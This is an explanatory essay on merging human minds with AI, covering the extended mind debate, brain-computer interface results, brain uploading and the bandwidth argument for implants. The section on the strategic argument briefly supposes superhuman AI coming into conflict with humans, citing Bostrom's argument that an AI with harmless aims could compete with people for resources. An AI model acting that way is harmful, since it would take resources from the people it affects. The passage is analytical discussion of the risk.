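# Merging humans with AI: the best and worst cases and the risk to human autonomy

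## What does it mean to merge with AI?

Merging with AI means joining a human mind to an AI system in a lasting way, so that the AI does part of the person's perceiving, thinking or deciding. Philosophers of mind, brain engineers and technology executives all discuss the idea, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The executives tend to present it as a way for people to keep up with machines that may outthink them. Even one speaker can mean several things. Torres recounts in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that a merger might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and has also called uploading brains to the cloud "the full-on-crazy version".

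A solicitor might use an AI assistant from breakfast until bedtime to draft her letters, keep track of what she has promised clients and recommend which message to answer first. Most people would say that she uses the assistant heavily, and few would say that she has merged with it, but the difference is surprisingly hard to define. Having a device inside the body is not enough, because nobody thinks that people with pacemakers have merged minds with them. Dependence does not seem to be enough either, because a driver who gets lost without satellite navigation still does not seem joined to it. Perhaps the difference is that the solicitor reads the drafts and decides whether to send them, though plenty of people stop reading them.

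### Four forms of merger

The shallowest form of merging is constant reliance on an AI that stays outside the body, as in the solicitor's case. A deeper form uses a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. If the device connects to an AI, the person and the AI can exchange information without the person having to use their fingers and eyes.

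Gradual replacement, which is still hypothetical, goes further by substituting artificial parts for brain tissue, piece by piece. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary clinic in 2045 that sells "Merge", a bundle of enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

In the deepest form of merging, a mind would first be uploaded, hypothetically by copying or transferring it to a computer that reproduces the workings of the brain, and then joined with AI. Torres expects uploaded people to share memories so freely that they would all merge into one hive mind. This prediction treats uploading and joining as one step, but an uploaded mind could keep its memories private, and someone would have to choose or impose the joining.

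| Form | Where the processing happens | Can the step be undone? | Who can alter the AI part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reliance on an external AI | In the person's brain and, usually, on a company's servers | Yes, by stopping, though the person may have to relearn lost skills | The company, at any time; the user mostly through settings |
| BCI linked to an AI | In the brain, the device and usually a computer outside the head | Partly: the user may be able to switch off the link, but removing an implant takes surgery | The maker, through software updates; anyone who breaks into the link |
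| Gradual replacement | In artificial parts, in the skull or elsewhere, that take over from brain tissue | No, once the tissue is gone | Whoever makes and services the parts |
| Uploading, then joining with AI | On computers | No, if the process destroys the brain; if the brain survives, so does the original person, whatever happens to the copy | Whoever runs the computers, and perhaps the uploaded mind itself |

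The last column changes least from row to row. A company can change how the solicitor's letters come out by updating its assistant overnight, without access to her brain. Her ability to walk away shrinks as the merger deepens, and even in the first row it can be smaller than it looks. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) poses the problem of whether someone whose performance falls after losing the AI has changed or is simply missing a useful resource. A carpenter without a saw works badly but has lost no skill. But if months of reliance have weakened the solicitor's own drafting, closing the app does not undo that change.

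### Terms used in the debate

Therapy restores a function that a person has lost, while enhancement raises a capacity above its ordinary level. Turner and Schneider give the example of an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, which a laboratory at the University of Southern California was developing for people with severe memory impairment. The chip would be therapy for those patients but an enhancement for a healthy student who wanted to memorise the tax code. Some philosophers reject the distinction because many cases are hard to classify.

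A posthuman is a being changed so radically that it is no longer clearly human by present standards. An uploaded mind that has no body and does not age would be an example.

Numerical identity means being one and the same individual over time, which is different from being exactly alike. Two new copies of a novel are exactly alike but are still two books, while a copy that becomes worn after ten years in a rucksack is still the same book. An upload might have all of the original person's memories and still not be that person.

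Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons, though philosophers disagree about what makes them one's own. A man who asks an AI to find him jobs near his elderly mother is using it to serve what he values. But if the AI has steered him, over many months, into no longer caring where his mother lives, his autonomy is in doubt even if he gets every job he asks for.

### From symbiosis to singularity

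The idea is much older than chatbots. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Partners in a symbiosis remain separate, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* describes Licklider's paper as framing humans and computers as contributors to a joint process.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cast doubt on the human partner's future in his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-human Era". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence, with unpredictable consequences for civilisation and human nature. The name comes from black holes, where the normal laws of physics break down. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with the more optimistic subtitle "When Humans Transcend Biology". Turner and Schneider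 describe the future he imagines as a utopia in which a benevolent superintelligence ends ageing, disease and poverty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes a passage from Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge" that warns of conflict between species and calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

Kurzweil belongs to the transhumanist movement, which holds that people should be free to use technology to exceed human limits, and that doing so would be good. The World Transhumanist Association first set out the movement's tenets formally in 1998. That same year, two philosophers published an argument that, if it is right, makes a modest kind of merger ordinary.

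### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of its examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, so pressing it is part of their thinking.

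A future player might have a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the screen does. If the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button's work differently, because the computation has the same structure and only its location has changed. They argue more generally that if part of the world does something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. This principle removes much of the difference between the first two rows of the table. If an assistant on a phone and an assistant on a brain chip do the same job in the same way, either both are part of the user's thinking or neither is.

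The better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address in it. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

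In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers argue that the information in Otto's notebook can count as his beliefs even if his connection to it is slow and clumsy. They compare him to Lucy, whose biological memory has a poor link to the rest of her brain. Lucy retrieves the address less efficiently than Inga does, but she plainly still believes it. However, they allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone, so an extended mind need not involve any consciousness outside the head.

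Four features make Otto's case clear:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- The information is available without difficulty.
- He endorses it automatically when he reads it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers thought the first three conditions were crucial and the fourth arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition. Upkeep might matter for AI because a company maintains the chatbot, whereas Otto looks after his notebook himself.

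Critics object that causing a thought is different from being part of it. Strong coffee changes how the solicitor thinks, but nobody counts it as part of her mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa in 2001, and Robert Rupert in 2009, disputed the boundary between coupling and constitution, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) still treats it as contested. Unlike coffee, Otto's notebook carries information about where the museum is, and the entry guides him to 53rd Street just as a memory would. A critic can accept this and still deny that playing the role of a memory is enough to make the notebook part of his mind. This is roughly the position of embedded cognition, the rival view that minds rely heavily on their surroundings without those surroundings becoming, in the words of *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, "literal parts of the agent's mind". Both camps expect Otto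 to walk to the same street, so it is hard to see what experiment would decide between them.

Whether we count a device as part of the mind still has consequences. Turner and Schneider consider a patient who relies on a device to make up for failing memory. She has become dependent on the device if it lies outside her mind, but arguably more autonomous if it is part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. On that view, an unannounced update to the solicitor's assistant could be morally similar to interfering with the solicitor. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* defends the weaker claim that even if the AI is only scaffolding for thought, whoever systematically disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

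### Has the merger already begun?

Torres's title says that it has. The four conditions give a way of checking, at least for someone who accepts the extended mind thesis.

Most people don't meet the constancy condition, which requires that they rarely act without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 31% of American adults report interacting with AI several times a day, and even that falls well short of the condition. The solicitor probably meets it. She also meets the availability condition, as long as she has a signal and a subscription. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the Internet would probably fail their test except for users who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, which is a fair description of her.

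Language models have trouble meeting the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but a careful user checks a model's answers, because they tend to sound confident whether or not they are right. Margondai and colleagues therefore conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". An awkward consequence is that the solicitor gets closer to merging with her assistant by checking it less, which is a worse way to use it. The conclusion also depends on evidence of overconfidence that comes largely from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and it may not hold for a much more reliable model, which would deserve more trust.

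According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Andy Clark's "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025) argues that AI systems can in principle work as parts of an extended mind, and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the person's own. These habits seem to conflict with automatic endorsement. Otto manages both because he can check a fact when he writes it down and then trust it when he reads it back. The solicitor has to check a fresh draft as she reads it, because nobody vetted the text beforehand. She could instead vet the assistant as a whole and then trust its drafts without checking each one, much as people trust their own memories, but she would then depend on the assistant being reliable.

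The answer differs from task to task. The list of promises to clients, if she dictated it herself and always consults it, meets all four conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. The drafts and recommendations mostly don't meet them. If the thesis is true, a small merger with AI has begun, in the same sense that one began with notebooks. The tasks that don't meet the conditions are the ones that make AI different from a notebook. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) points out that writing took over memory and the calculator took over arithmetic, whereas current AI can take over judgement.

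Some philosophers have responded with looser categories. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed the term "AI extenders" for systems that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic endorsement, and Margondai and colleagues prefer that description. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined "midtended" for hybrid work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside resource extends.

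*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) goes further and claims that AI systems that accompany a person through daily life can move from modelling the person's thinking to being part of it. For this to happen, the system must predict the person accurately, and the two must adapt to each other and keep influencing each other. But a secretary who has worked for someone for thirty years also meets these requirements. This would not trouble Clark and Chalmers, who allowed that a secretary might embody a person's beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd has the same reason to doubt the claim about AI.

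There is also the matter of whose mind gets extended. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected an OpenAI language model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the model, which they named Digital Andy, was itself an extended system. They decided that it was not, mainly because a separate app looked up the passages and handed them over. Otto starts his own searches. Since every exchange began and ended with the app, they saw no reason to call the app part of the model's processing when one could equally call the model part of the app's. (The three did not agree on how much this matters.)

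The same reasoning applies to people. Clark has held that human cognition stays centred on the organism even when it spreads beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this view with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the human is the extension. As long as the solicitor calls on the assistant when she wants something, any extended mind is centred on her. If the assistant notices that a letter is due, drafts it, asks for her signature and sends it, the assistant starts and finishes the process, and the solicitor extends it by signing.

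## How far has the technology come?

Constant reliance on AI needs only a phone. The other three forms of merger need hardware that connects to the brain or replaces it, and of these only the BCI exists. The results below come from people with paralysis, many of whom have also lost their speech. Engineers designed the implants to restore some of their lost function, so the evidence is almost entirely about therapy.

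### How an implant reads the brain

Nerve cells communicate by sending brief electrical pulses. Recording the pulses of individual cells requires electrodes very close to them. Vance's *The Merge* describes how, in January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh's injury stops the commands from reaching his muscles, but his motor cortex still produces them when he tries to move.

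Software called a decoder has to learn what the firing means. A paralysed person makes no movement to match with the firing, so researchers show a target on a screen and ask the person to try to reach it, or show a sentence and ask them to try to say it. The decoder gets many stretches of firing, each paired with what the person was attempting, and adjusts itself until it can predict the attempt from the firing. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that people operate by trying to type with paralysed fingers, and as few as 30 sentences were enough to calibrate it.

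Decoding speech takes an extra stage. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls the mouth and throat. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, so the system's mistakes are often good English. For example, he rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct".

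The decoder loses accuracy over time because the electrodes shift slightly and the tissue around them changes, so the same attempt produces a somewhat different signal a week later. The usual remedy is to repeat the training exercise, daily if necessary, though the system that Card and colleagues built recalibrates itself in the background while the man talks. To cope with these changes, Neuralink has trained a general model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings. In a statement quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), the company says calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some users.

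Simpler systems can go much longer between recalibrations. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, though six commands are far easier to tell apart than 125,000 words.

### Turning attempted speech into words

Speech decoders have improved quickly. The standard measure of their accuracy is the word error rate, roughly the share of words that come out wrong. The 2021 result below appears in the review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*. The two 2023 results appear in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026), which compares them with Neuralink's latest announcement.

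| Team | User | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 2021 | Man paralysed by a stroke | 50 | 15.2 | 25.6% |
| Stanford, 2023 | Person with ALS | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | Woman with severe paralysis | 1,024 | 78 | About 25% |
| University of California, Davis, 2026, speaking with sound | Man with ALS | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
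| University of California, Davis, 2026, mouthing silently | The same man | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 (company announcement) | Person with ALS | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

The two rows for Davis come from the study by Card and colleagues, and they show why quoting a single figure is risky. The decoder was more than 99% accurate when the man copied sentences from a screen while producing sound, which he found tiring. He was considerably faster when he only mouthed the words, but the decoder made more mistakes. In conversations at home, he averaged 56 words a minute. Nobody can calculate an exact error rate for those conversations, because only he knows what he meant to say. He rated 53% of his sentences as correct straight away and another 26% as mostly correct, and he fixed a further 13%. The remaining 8% or so failed.

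He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. This is much stronger evidence that the device is useful than a fast session in a laboratory. But the equipment is still cumbersome. Wires pass through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day.

Neuralink's wireless device reached 75 words a minute in one participant's first week, which would be remarkable if it held up. 江流川 points out that the company has not said whether the figure is a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the trial will enrol about six people and will mainly test safety, with speech performance as a secondary measure. Neuralink had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the result when it announced it.

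All the results in the table depend on the user trying to speak. Inner speech, the silent voice in which people talk to themselves, is harder to decode because the person isn't trying to move anything. Kunz and colleagues reported on decoding it in the journal *Cell* in 2025. The news report *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) describes that year's work as real-time decoding whose accuracy was still unstable. The same report covers a 23-second video in which a Neuralink participant imagines saying "I love you" and a synthetic version of his old voice speaks the words. He had to imagine the phrase deliberately, and the report says the implant does not pick up stray thoughts or memories. The video gives no error rate.

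### What the companies have, and what they forecast

Neuralink is the best known of the companies, and its implant is still experimental. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's posts, lists 21 participants at the end of January 2026. By November the company was claiming more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device.

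Participants use Neuralink's implant to browse the web, play games and write messages. One has fed himself with a robotic arm, and some have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The threads in Arbaugh's brain partly retracted after his operation, but Neuralink says its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people. It also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device.

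Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so the score rises with both speed and precision. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 and said this beat most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked that comparison. The man in the Davis study reached 2.9, although his electrodes were in the speech area.

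Arbaugh's implant reads intended movements and sends them to a computer, so Vance overstates in writing that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". A prototype from October 2026 comes closer to a merger. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Neuralink's engineers added a way for a participant to start an agent based on Grok, Musk's AI model, and give it tasks without using his hands or voice. This is a real gain in independence for someone who cannot speak, but the solicitor can already do much the same by talking to her phone.

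Several rivals want to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Synchron places its device in a blood vessel, which spares the patient open brain surgery but leaves the electrodes further from the cells, so they record less detail. Synchron raised $200 million in November 2025, according to the Observer. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. The company plans to connect with neurons using molecules and carry information by ultrasound. These are research aims, and it says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

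Subsense plans to have users inhale nanoparticles through the nose, then wear a cap containing magnetic coils that would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is still running experiments on mice. The cap it showed at its September event was a non-working mock-up.

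Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text with sensors worn outside the head. Bashkansky (2026), who had just joined the company, explains its method in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. Conduit records people's brain activity while they write and trains a model to predict text similar in meaning to what they wrote. She reports that the similarity rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each equal improvement needs several times as much data as the one before. She gives no word error rate and acknowledges being vague about the hardware.

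Bashkansky argues that decoding need not be perfect, because a language model with information about the user's current work can fill in the gaps, much as a phone uses a map to correct a poor GPS signal. This is plausible, but it makes the results harder to judge. A good enough model could predict many of a programmer's next requests from the screen alone. Measuring how much the headband adds would require running the same model with the same context and no brain data.

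The forecasts are far more ambitious than any of these results. Bashkansky imagines people working by headband in 2027 and an AI that feels like a sixth sense by 2035. Neuralink aims for speech at 140 words a minute, and Musk promised in October 2026 that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". The fastest speech results in the table reach only a little over half of Neuralink's target. Reaching these speeds would not necessarily help people keep up with AI.

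### Why sending information in is harder

Nearly all of these results concern reading from the brain. Present BCIs can let users send input to an AI without using their fingers, but users still get the AI's answer by looking at a screen or listening, as everyone else does.

A speech decoder can work with a few hundred electrodes, which sample a tiny fraction of the cells involved in speaking, because the cells' activity is correlated and a language model can correct mistakes. There is no similar shortcut for writing to the brain. An electrode that passes current excites whatever cells and fibres are near its tip, including some that would not normally fire together. Stronger current reaches more cells but is less precise, and too much can damage tissue.

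Another problem is that nobody knows which pattern of firing to write into Inga's brain to make her believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. The pattern probably involves a great many cells and would be different in Otto. When researchers train a speech decoder, by contrast, they know which sentence the person is trying to say because they put it on the screen.

Stimulation works best where the body's layout shows which spot to stimulate for a given effect. The inner ear is arranged by pitch, so a cochlear implant can give deaf people useful hearing with about two dozen electrodes or fewer, once the brain has learned to interpret the signals. Stimulating the part of the brain that handles touch can produce a tingle in a particular finger, and stimulating the visual cortex can produce spots of light. Producing these sensations is still far from putting a complex thought, such as a legal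 argument, into someone's head. Even in Bashkansky's optimistic timeline, Conduit doesn't start on general writing to the brain until about 2030.

### How close is uploading?

An upload would need a map of the brain's wiring and enough knowledge of how each part behaves to make a working copy, which is far more than a link to the brain requires. Researchers have made the most progress on the map.

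The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists in Cambridge published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them in 1986. Four decades later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram alone isn't enough for such a simulation, because it shows which cells connect but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It also leaves out the chemical signals that spread between cells with no direct connection.

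Work on the fruit fly has gone better than earlier work on the worm would suggest. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another team used the map to build a simulation from very simple model neurons. When they switched on the simulated cells that detect sugar, the activity spread to cells that drive feeding, and experiments on living flies largely confirmed the model's predictions. That is impressive for a model built from wiring and a few assumptions about how neurons fire. But it covers particular reflexes and does not simulate learning or hunger.

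In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. The researchers had first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' wiring with their activity. The sample was about one five-hundredth of the brain. Later that year, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. They built it from general data about mouse cells and their connections, so it models a typical mouse cortex, whereas an upload would have to copy a specific individual.

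In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, built from 1,400 terabytes of image data. A whole brain, with about 86 billion neurons, is more than a million times larger, so the images alone would take up well over a billion terabytes at the same resolution. Faster microscopes and cheaper storage may solve that problem. It is less clear how anyone would measure the strength and behaviour of each connection in a particular person's brain, or how those connections change as the person learns. The detailed maps also come from dead tissue cut into extremely thin slices, so any upload made this way would destroy the original brain.

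### Has any device improved a healthy mind?

Nobody appears to have shown that a brain device lets a healthy person reason or remember better than they could with a screen and keyboard. Neuralink's cursor record may be faster than most people's use of a mouse, but it measures pointing speed rather than reasoning, and the participants are paralysed.

The closest thing to a memory implant comes from the research behind the artificial hippocampus that Turner and Schneider discuss. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded firing in the hippocampus while patients remembered pictures, then stimulated the same region with patterns based on those recordings. The patients' scores rose by about a third. All of them had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment, so the study doesn't show what the method would do for a healthy student.

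Some researchers have stimulated healthy people's brains by passing weak currents through the scalp, which requires no surgery. In 2022 a team at Boston University reported that four days of this stimulation improved older adults' recall of word lists for at least a month, compared with a sham treatment.

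## Would merging let humans keep up with AI?

Brain devices may one day improve healthy minds, but the executives who advocate merging want an improvement large enough for people to keep up with AI.

### The strategic argument

Neither Altman nor Musk sets out the argument in steps, but their statements fit together roughly like this:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans.
2. Humans and AI will be two separate groups with rival aims, and they will come into conflict.
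3. Merging would give humans enough of AI's ability to hold their own.
4. The merged party would still look after human interests.

If all four are true, humans have a strong reason to merge. Altman writes in his 2017 essay that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species will clash if both want to dominate and only one can. He would prefer "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes Musk saying that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and that the same could happen to humans.

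Musk also thinks slow communication with machines holds people back. According to Fortune (2024), he expects AI to get bored waiting for people, who communicate at a few bits per second when it can manage terabits (trillions of bits). He compares this to "talking to a tree".

### Will AI surpass people, and would conflict follow?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Its "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear right answers, and a model that succeeds at a task only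 half the time is not dependable. Still, this evidence supports the first premise, at least for that kind of work.

The premise about conflict is weaker. Altman's version applies only if both sides want the same thing, and an AI might have no interest in dominating anyone. Musk's comparison with primates suggests that people could still be harmed. Gorillas lost much of their range because people wanted the land, and the gorillas' lack of ambition didn't protect them. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability. It argues more generally that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an AI with harmless-sounding aims could still compete with people for those resources.

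A bigger difficulty is that there would be more than two sides. Unless someone prevents it, people who merge with AIs would share the world with other AIs that have no human part to slow them down. Merged people might also oppose one another, as citizens of rival states or customers of rival companies. Altman's single team would therefore need a political agreement as well as the technology to merge.

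### Are slow fingers the problem?

In a 2018 interview, Musk called fingers "just too slow." Teslarati reports that he put typing at about 10 bits per second, compared with a trillion for a computer. He said in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, that he expected Neuralink users to reach 100 or even 1,000 bits per second in the coming years, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years.

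Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at the same 10 bits per second and draw the opposite conclusion. Their method is to ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, and a word has about five characters. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. So the typist's rate is:

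2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Hitting a key slightly harder does not count, because the text comes out the same.

If fingers were the bottleneck, people should take in information much faster than they can type it. Zheng and Meister tested this with a sport in which competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister argues that neither the fingers nor the voice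 can be a tight bottleneck, because perception and movement run at such similar rates.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, although they get 13 for a spoken presentation. Estimates for speech depend on what is counted, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds and 13 for the words. A factor of four hardly matters to Musk's comparison, though, because he compares human rates with trillions of bits per second.

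The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024). He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". But Sauerbrei also told Zimmer that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and the solicitor would need to speed up conscious work.

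Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics and so has a stake in the answer, also accepts that people make decisions slowly. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that describing the posture of just 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits per second. He imagines a game in which the player throws a basketball into one hoop on seeing a cat and into another on seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, yet a player who only said "left" or "right" would lose the fun of the game. Angle adds that reading a slow decision from the brain may take a detailed recording, just as a camera needs many pixels to capture a short number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants for paralysed people, but they don't support the claim that better implants would let people think at the speed of AI.

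Musk's view could still be right if there were a fast stream of finished thoughts inside the head that no behaviour reveals. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, allows for this, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, but explains why tapping such a stream might not help much. The brain prepares words that the person never says and actions that they cancel, so a system that decodes all of this activity still needs the person to choose what to send. Waiting for them to confirm limits the system to their speed, while sending without confirmation is faster but lets through some messages they would have held back.

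Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute is just under 12 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's count. That speed would greatly help someone who cannot speak, but it is slower than a lecturer talks.

### Would a better connection help anyway?

Bostrom made a similar objection to brain implants in 2014. He argued that people are limited by how quickly the brain can make sense of data, so sending in more would achieve little unless someone also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Zheng and Meister's figures fit this argument. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and people use roughly one bit in every hundred million.

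mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes the point with bonobos, whose eyes, ears and hands are much like ours but whose brains are organised differently. On this view, a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink would still be a bonobo. An advocate of merging could answer that the implant would connect the bonobo to an AI, which does a great deal of processing of its own. This is a fair reply, but then the extra ability comes from the AI, and people can already use an AI without surgery.

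Bostrom also objected that external devices provide most of the benefits of an implant without the risk of infection or brain damage. Zheng and Meister give the example of early retinal implants, which were designed to send images to the eye's surviving cells. After decades of work, every recipient was still legally blind, while an app that described the scene aloud was already practical in 2018. A newer retinal implant called PRIMA did better in a trial published in 2025, allowing many people with advanced macular degeneration to read letters again. And as Angle says, a person who wants to see her children's faces will not be satisfied with a description of them. But the strategic argument depends only on what people can get done.

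A slow connection may not even make it much harder to give orders. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot when both speakers know the same background. The solicitor can say "same terms as last year's lease" in two seconds and set off hours of drafting if her assistant has read all her files.

### How fast could a merged person work?

Suppose the solicitor faces a case that would take her 100 hours alone. Let h be the share of the work that her biological brain still has to do, and k the number of times faster the AI works than she does. If the two take turns, then:

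speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967. Suppose the AI is 100 times faster and she keeps 5% of the work, perhaps deciding on strategy and checking the advice. Her share takes five hours and the AI's takes 57 minutes, so they finish in just under six hours, about 17 times faster than she did before. An AI that could do the whole case alone would finish in one hour. However fast the AI is, her share still takes five hours, so as long as she keeps 5% of the work, she can never be more than 20 times faster than before.

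An implant could shorten her five hours by removing the typing and reading. If these took one hour and the implant eliminated that hour, she and the AI would finish in a little under five hours, still five times as long as the AI alone. The implant would have to speed up her thinking to save much more time.

| AI's speed advantage (k) | Speed-up if the human keeps 5% of the work | How many times faster the AI is alone than the pair | Human share at which the pair works at half the AI's speed |
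|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1.45 | 11% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 5.95 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 50.95 | 0.1% |

Advocates of merging therefore face a dilemma. If the solicitor keeps her 5% share, she falls further behind each time the AI gets faster. If she cuts her share to stay close, the AI does nearly all the work, and at a thousandfold advantage she has six minutes for the whole case. She could approve the advice in that time, but she probably couldn't judge whether it was sound.

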